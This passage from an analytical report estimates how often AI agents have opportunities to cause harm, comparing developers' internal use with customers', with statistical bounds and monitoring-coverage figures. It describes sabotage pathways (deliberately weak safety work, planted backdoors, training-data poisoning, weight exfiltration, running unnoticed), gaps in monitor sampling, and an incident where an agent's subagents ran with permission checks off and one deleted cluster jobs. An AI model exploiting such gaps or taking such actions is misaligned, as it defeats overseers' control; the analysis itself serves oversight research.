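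In the readable traffic, an estimated 10,500 of the 60,000 episodes with a reachable opportunity, or 17.5%, had a present one. Applying that share to the 25,000 adds about 4,400 opportunities, for a total of about 14,900 in 1.25 million episodes, or 1.19%. But the operator has read none of the 250,000 episodes, so it has no evidence that 17.5% is the right share for them.

### Worst-case bounds

The operator can avoid that assumption by calculating the total twice, once with no present opportunities in the missing episodes and once with as many as possible. The true figure lies between the two results if the count for the readable episodes is right.

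| What the operator uses for the 250,000 unreadable episodes | Opportunities in them | Total | Rate in 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of episodes | 0 to 250,000 | 10,500 to 260,500 | 0.84% to 20.84% |
| The tool lists | 0 to 25,000 | 10,500 to 35,500 | 0.84% to 2.84% |
| The tool lists, and the 17.5% share from readable traffic | About 4,400 | About 14,900 | 1.19% |

The tool lists narrow the range by a factor of ten without anyone reading a customer's work. If the propensity is one in 10,000, the operator should expect between 1.1 and 3.6 deletions a month.

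*The Agent Incident Registry* used the same method for uncertain labels. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent had acted or played some other part, such as being the target of an attack. Under the registry's labels, 33% of the records in which the agent acted involved real harm. Resolving every debatable case to make this share as low as possible gave 27%, and resolving them to make it as high as possible gave 42%. These bounds allow for any mistakes in the debatable labels, but they describe only the registry's records.

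Worst-case bounds don't include sampling error. The estimate of 10,500 has an interval of roughly 9,000 to 12,700, so a more cautious range for the total is 9,000 to 37,700, or 0.7% to 3.0%. Like the ceiling from the permission inventory, the upper end is valid only if the tool lists are complete.

Sampling more of the readable episodes would barely narrow this range, because most of its width comes from the unreadable ones. The operator could instead ask the customers who bar retention to run the opportunity count on their own systems and report only the total. Suppose customers with 15,000 of the 25,000 reachable opportunities agree, and they find that 2,000 are present. The other 10,000 remain unknown, so the overall total lies between 12,500 and 22,500, or 1.0% to 1.8% of the 1.25 million episodes.

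## Developers' internal use compared with customers' use

Internal use is the use of agents by the staff and systems of the company that develops the model. It tends to leave better records than customers' use, and the company can usually read its own staff's trajectories more fully than anyone else's. If an operator can't read a fifth of its customers' episodes, it could therefore measure the opportunity rate among employees and apply it to that fifth. However, internal use also gives agents access to things that almost no customer has.

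### What agents can reach inside a developer

Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and safeguards work, sometimes without a human operator, according to the company's February 2026 risk report. The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases.

The February report covers eight pathways, which are ways that a misaligned agent could make a later catastrophe more likely. Six of them run through the developer's own systems:

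| Pathway | What an agent would need, roughly |
|---|---|
| Doing deliberately weak work on safety research | A safety research task |
| Undermining a particular safety project | Access to the project's code, data or results |
| Planting backdoors in code to help a future model | Permission to change code that the future model will interact with |
| Poisoning a future model's training data | Permission to change that data |
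| Copying its own weights out of the company | A route to the weights and a connection to the outside |
| Running unnoticed inside the company | Computing power that nobody is watching |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.)

The opportunity rates for these six pathways probably differ a lot. Nearly every episode of safety research gives an agent a chance to do deliberately weak work, but few agents come close to having access to the model weights. A single combined rate of "opportunities for sabotage" would therefore mostly measure how much safety research the company does.

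The other two pathways are sabotaging research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from its internal use of its agents. They are likely to get many of the most powerful permissions inside the company first, and large amounts of computing power are easiest to reach from there.

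Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) comes close to estimating reachable opportunities. It covers Claude Mythos Preview but leaves out customers' use, because Anthropic had released the model to only a few customers. Anthropic's staff used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, though it lacked permission to manage access controls. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six internal pathways, and that limited access alone couldn't rule out any of them. The report describes what the model could reach somewhere in the company, but doesn't estimate the share of episodes in which it had those opportunities.

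An inventory of one agent's permissions may also understate what all the agents can reach together. The February report relies partly on the expectation that Claude won't get higher security permissions than a single insider. METR objected in an earlier version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Claude could presumably look for exploits across a much larger surface than any one employee. METR called this a minor issue and dropped it after Anthropic revised its report.

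### Models, safeguards and users

Employees often use models that customers can't get. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview internally before releasing them, and in August it disclosed a slightly more capable "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In Lia and Roy Dipta's simulated apps, more capable models came across more of the planted hazards. An opportunity rate measured with Model 2 could therefore overstate the rate for customers, even on the same tasks.

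Internal use can also change abruptly. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* recounts that OpenAI paused one internal deployment to build new safeguards. A rate measured in the month before such a pause might not hold in the month after it.

A developer's staff can also have fewer safeguards than its customers do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report on the security blog rud.is, describes a case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many programs that were running or waiting to run on the cluster.

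Anthropic learned about these agents only because of the deletion, and it would probably not have known about the opportunity if the subagent had deleted nothing. It believes the subagent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the permission checks. In late August, it was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

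Customers also switch off safeguards, for instance by starting Claude Code in bypass mode. Comparing only customers and staff would leave out the contractors whose exchanges ran without the bioweapon classifiers for 11 months.

An AI company's staff and its customers also do different work. The riskier groups of tool calls on Anthropic's public API included moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, with an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, and retrieving patients' medical records, with 4.4. The company's staff probably do very little of either, but they spend much more of their time on model training, which few customers do.

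A developer's staff may be better than its customers at directing an agent and noticing its mistakes, but they may also watch it less. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction, that people paid less attention, or both.

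The decline doesn't show how many sessions had no effective human check. If an employee intervenes six times in one session and not at all in the next, the average is three, but the agent ran unwatched in one of the two. The employee figures also can't be compared directly with customers' figures, because Anthropic reports customers' interruptions as a share of turns rather than per session.

### How much of the record developers can read

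OpenAI has published the highest coverage figure. In March 2026, it announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using a model that reads everything the agent saw and did. The monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

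These alerts are not opportunities. The monitor looks for signs of misalignment, so an agent that could wipe a training cluster and simply does its job triggers nothing. Suppose OpenAI monitored 20 million trajectories, and each of the 1,000 alerts was a real harmful action in a different episode. The same alerts would fit very different opportunity rates:

| Opportunity rate | Opportunities | Implied propensity |
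|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5% |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |

The absence of alerts at the highest level is hard to interpret for the same reason. By the rule of three, it implies an upper bound of about three such cases in 20 million trajectories, provided that the monitor would recognize them. But it doesn't put a bound on the agents' propensity to misbehave this way without a count of their opportunities to do so. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, though employees probably report the most conspicuous misbehavior, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

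The missing 0.1% comes mostly from custom or local setups. In this example it would be up to 20,000 trajectories, so leaving it out could lower the measured opportunity rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. But for a rare and very serious harm, those trajectories could contain most of the opportunities, because unusual setups may well have unusual permissions.

Anthropic's coverage has been less complete. In February, it monitored at least 10% of most employees' Claude Code prompts. METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. By April, Anthropic had two kinds of monitor, and rud.is gives the same sampling rates for August:

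| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads only the agent's output | Monitor that also reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent software | All output that includes extended thinking (written reasoning) | 25% of exchanges with action tool calls |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of output that includes extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | None | 0.02% |

The second kind also reads anything the first kind flags. In total, the second kind reads about half of the text from agents at some point. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

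A monitor that counts opportunities for harm needs access to tool results, which appear in the prompt, so the monitor with the highest coverage is less useful for this purpose.

The review process can also leave out relevant cases. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, chosen by software that favors the catastrophic pathways. Monitors had flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs, but the software didn't select them for review. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the software focuses on the catastrophic pathways. An analyst who counted deletions only in the trajectories people read would have missed both incidents.

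Low coverage matters much less for estimating a rate than for catching an individual incident. A random sample of 0.2% of ten million episodes contains 20,000. If 1% of those include an opportunity for harm, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 1.1%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Anthropic samples individual exchanges, not whole episodes, so longer episodes are more likely to be selected. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, if selections are independent, the chance that the monitor reads at least one exchange is about 9% for an episode with 46 exchanges and 1% for an episode with five. The analyst would need to retrieve each selected episode in full and weight it by the inverse of its chance of selection.

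Anthropic also relies on its monitoring coverage to argue that it would catch a misaligned model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post about the August report, sets out the argument that a model that tried to do harm would probably try several times, that at least one attempt would probably fall in monitored traffic, and that Anthropic would probably detect it and respond. Anthropic provides evidence for each step, but the argument depends on where the model has opportunities to do harm. If monitors read half of the relevant traffic, they have a 97% chance of reading at least one of five attempts. In traffic sampled at 0.2%, they have only an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

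Developers know much less about how their customers use agents. In February, Anthropic had no monitoring for sabotage in outside deployments and depended on users and researchers to report it. They can report only what they notice, and they will rarely notice an opportunity for sabotage that the agent didn't take. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would include some traffic from customers who now allow no retention.

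Because Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the customer data in the autonomy study, they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. The auto mode classifier's false-positive rate was also measured on employees' tool calls. An opportunity rate measured directly on customers' traffic may therefore still depend on error rates from internal use.

### Carrying a rate over to customers

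The simplest way to carry an internal rate over is to reweight it, using the staff's rate for each kind of task and the customers' mix of tasks. Suppose that 4% of the staff's infrastructure episodes, such as maintaining servers and databases, contain an opportunity to delete production data, compared with 0.5% of their other episodes. Staff spend 30% of their episodes on infrastructure, and customers spend 5%:

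staff rate = 0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.55%

estimated customer rate = 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.675%

For a million customer episodes, the unadjusted staff rate would predict 15,500 opportunities, and the adjusted rate predicts 6,750.

The adjusted rate is right only if a customer's episode is as likely to contain an opportunity as an employee's episode of the same kind. Credentials can easily break this assumption. Suppose that an opportunity arises in 10% of the episodes in which the agent holds a production credential and in no others, for both groups. Staff mostly work with restricted credentials, while customers often give the agent whatever credential is at hand:

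| Kind of task | Staff episodes with a production credential | Staff rate | Customer episodes with a production credential | Customer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 40% | 4% | 80% | 8% |
| Other | 5% | 0.5% | 15% | 1.5% |

The customers' true rate is now 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1.5%, or about 1.8%. This is nearly three times the adjusted estimate and higher than the staff rate, so the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Most of the error comes from the ordinary tasks, because customers do so many of them.

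The operator could fix this by grouping episodes by credential as well as by task. It can often get the customers' shares from their tool lists without reading any trajectories. It would then carry over only the 10% figure, which seems more likely to hold for both groups, although their approval rules and habits could still differ.

Reweighting fails completely when an opportunity exists only inside the company. Suppose 2% of the staff's infrastructure episodes contain an opportunity to alter a future model's training data. If 50,000 of a million customer episodes are infrastructure work, applying the staff's rate to them predicts 1,000 such opportunities. The true number is zero if none of the customers train models.

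An analyst can't use employees' episodes to estimate how often agents have the chance to do harm in tasks that no employee's agent performs, which may include handling patient records. The analyst has to either leave these tasks out of the estimate and report their share of customers' traffic, or put worst-case bounds on their rate.

Even tens of millions of internal trajectories come from a single organization, with one security team and largely shared systems. When estimating how much customers differ from one another, they count as roughly one customer. By contrast, a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied came from about 235,000 people. More internal data makes the estimate of the rate among staff more precise, but it doesn't show whether that rate applies to anyone else.

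Changes in the staff's rate may carry over to customers better than the rate itself. If a new model raises the staff's rate from 4% to 5% on the same infrastructure tasks with the same permissions, customers' rate might also rise by about a quarter when they get the model. This is only a rough guide, but staff often use a model first, so it could give the operator some warning.

Evidence from customers' use can also inform a developer's assessment of its internal use. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence of how the model behaves in situations that customers' agents encounter, but it provides much less evidence about the six internal pathways, which those agents may have had almost no opportunity to pursue.

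### Which group deserves more measurement

The argument for concentrating on internal use is that it offers fewer opportunities for harm, but the harm could be much worse. Suppose the developer's staff run a million episodes a month and customers run 50 million. On the figures above, staff agents would have 6,000 opportunities to alter training data, and customers' agents would have 337,500 to delete production data, at the estimated rate of 0.675%. If agents were equally likely to take either kind of opportunity, altering training data would have to be about 56 times as harmful as deleting production data for the total expected harm to be equal. It could easily be that harmful if the poisoned model later reached millions of users.

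Internal use is also easier to measure. OpenAI's monitor already reads nearly every internal coding trajectory, so the company could have it also check for opportunities to do harm without collecting new data. METR recommended that Anthropic do a similar, broad analysis of how the company uses AI, what opportunities for sabotage this creates, and how often warning signs occur. Alert counts and coverage percentages don't provide that analysis.

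The case for concentrating on customers is that they may run far more episodes, under more varied conditions, and that developers know far less about them. In the August report, however, Anthropic argues that outside use carries less risk because it is lower in volume and more conservative. The lower volume may partly reflect the models covered, since customers could get Mythos 5 only by invitation and couldn't get Model 2 at all. Customers could use a widely released model much more than its developer does. An inventory of customers' permissions would help to show whether their use is more conservative.

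For accidents such as deleting a database, customers' use probably deserves more attention, because the harm is similar wherever it happens, so the number of opportunities matters most. For sabotage of AI development, internal use is the better place to start, though some opportunities also exist in customers' use. For example, Anthropic expected governments and, in some cases, other frontier AI developers to use Opus 4.6.

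METR considered this a significant gap in the analysis, though it agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It wanted Anthropic to state explicitly that its conclusion depends on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, since such use could create greater opportunities for sabotage than exist at Anthropic. A handful of such companies would barely change an average over all customers, so Anthropic would need to ask them directly what their agents can reach.
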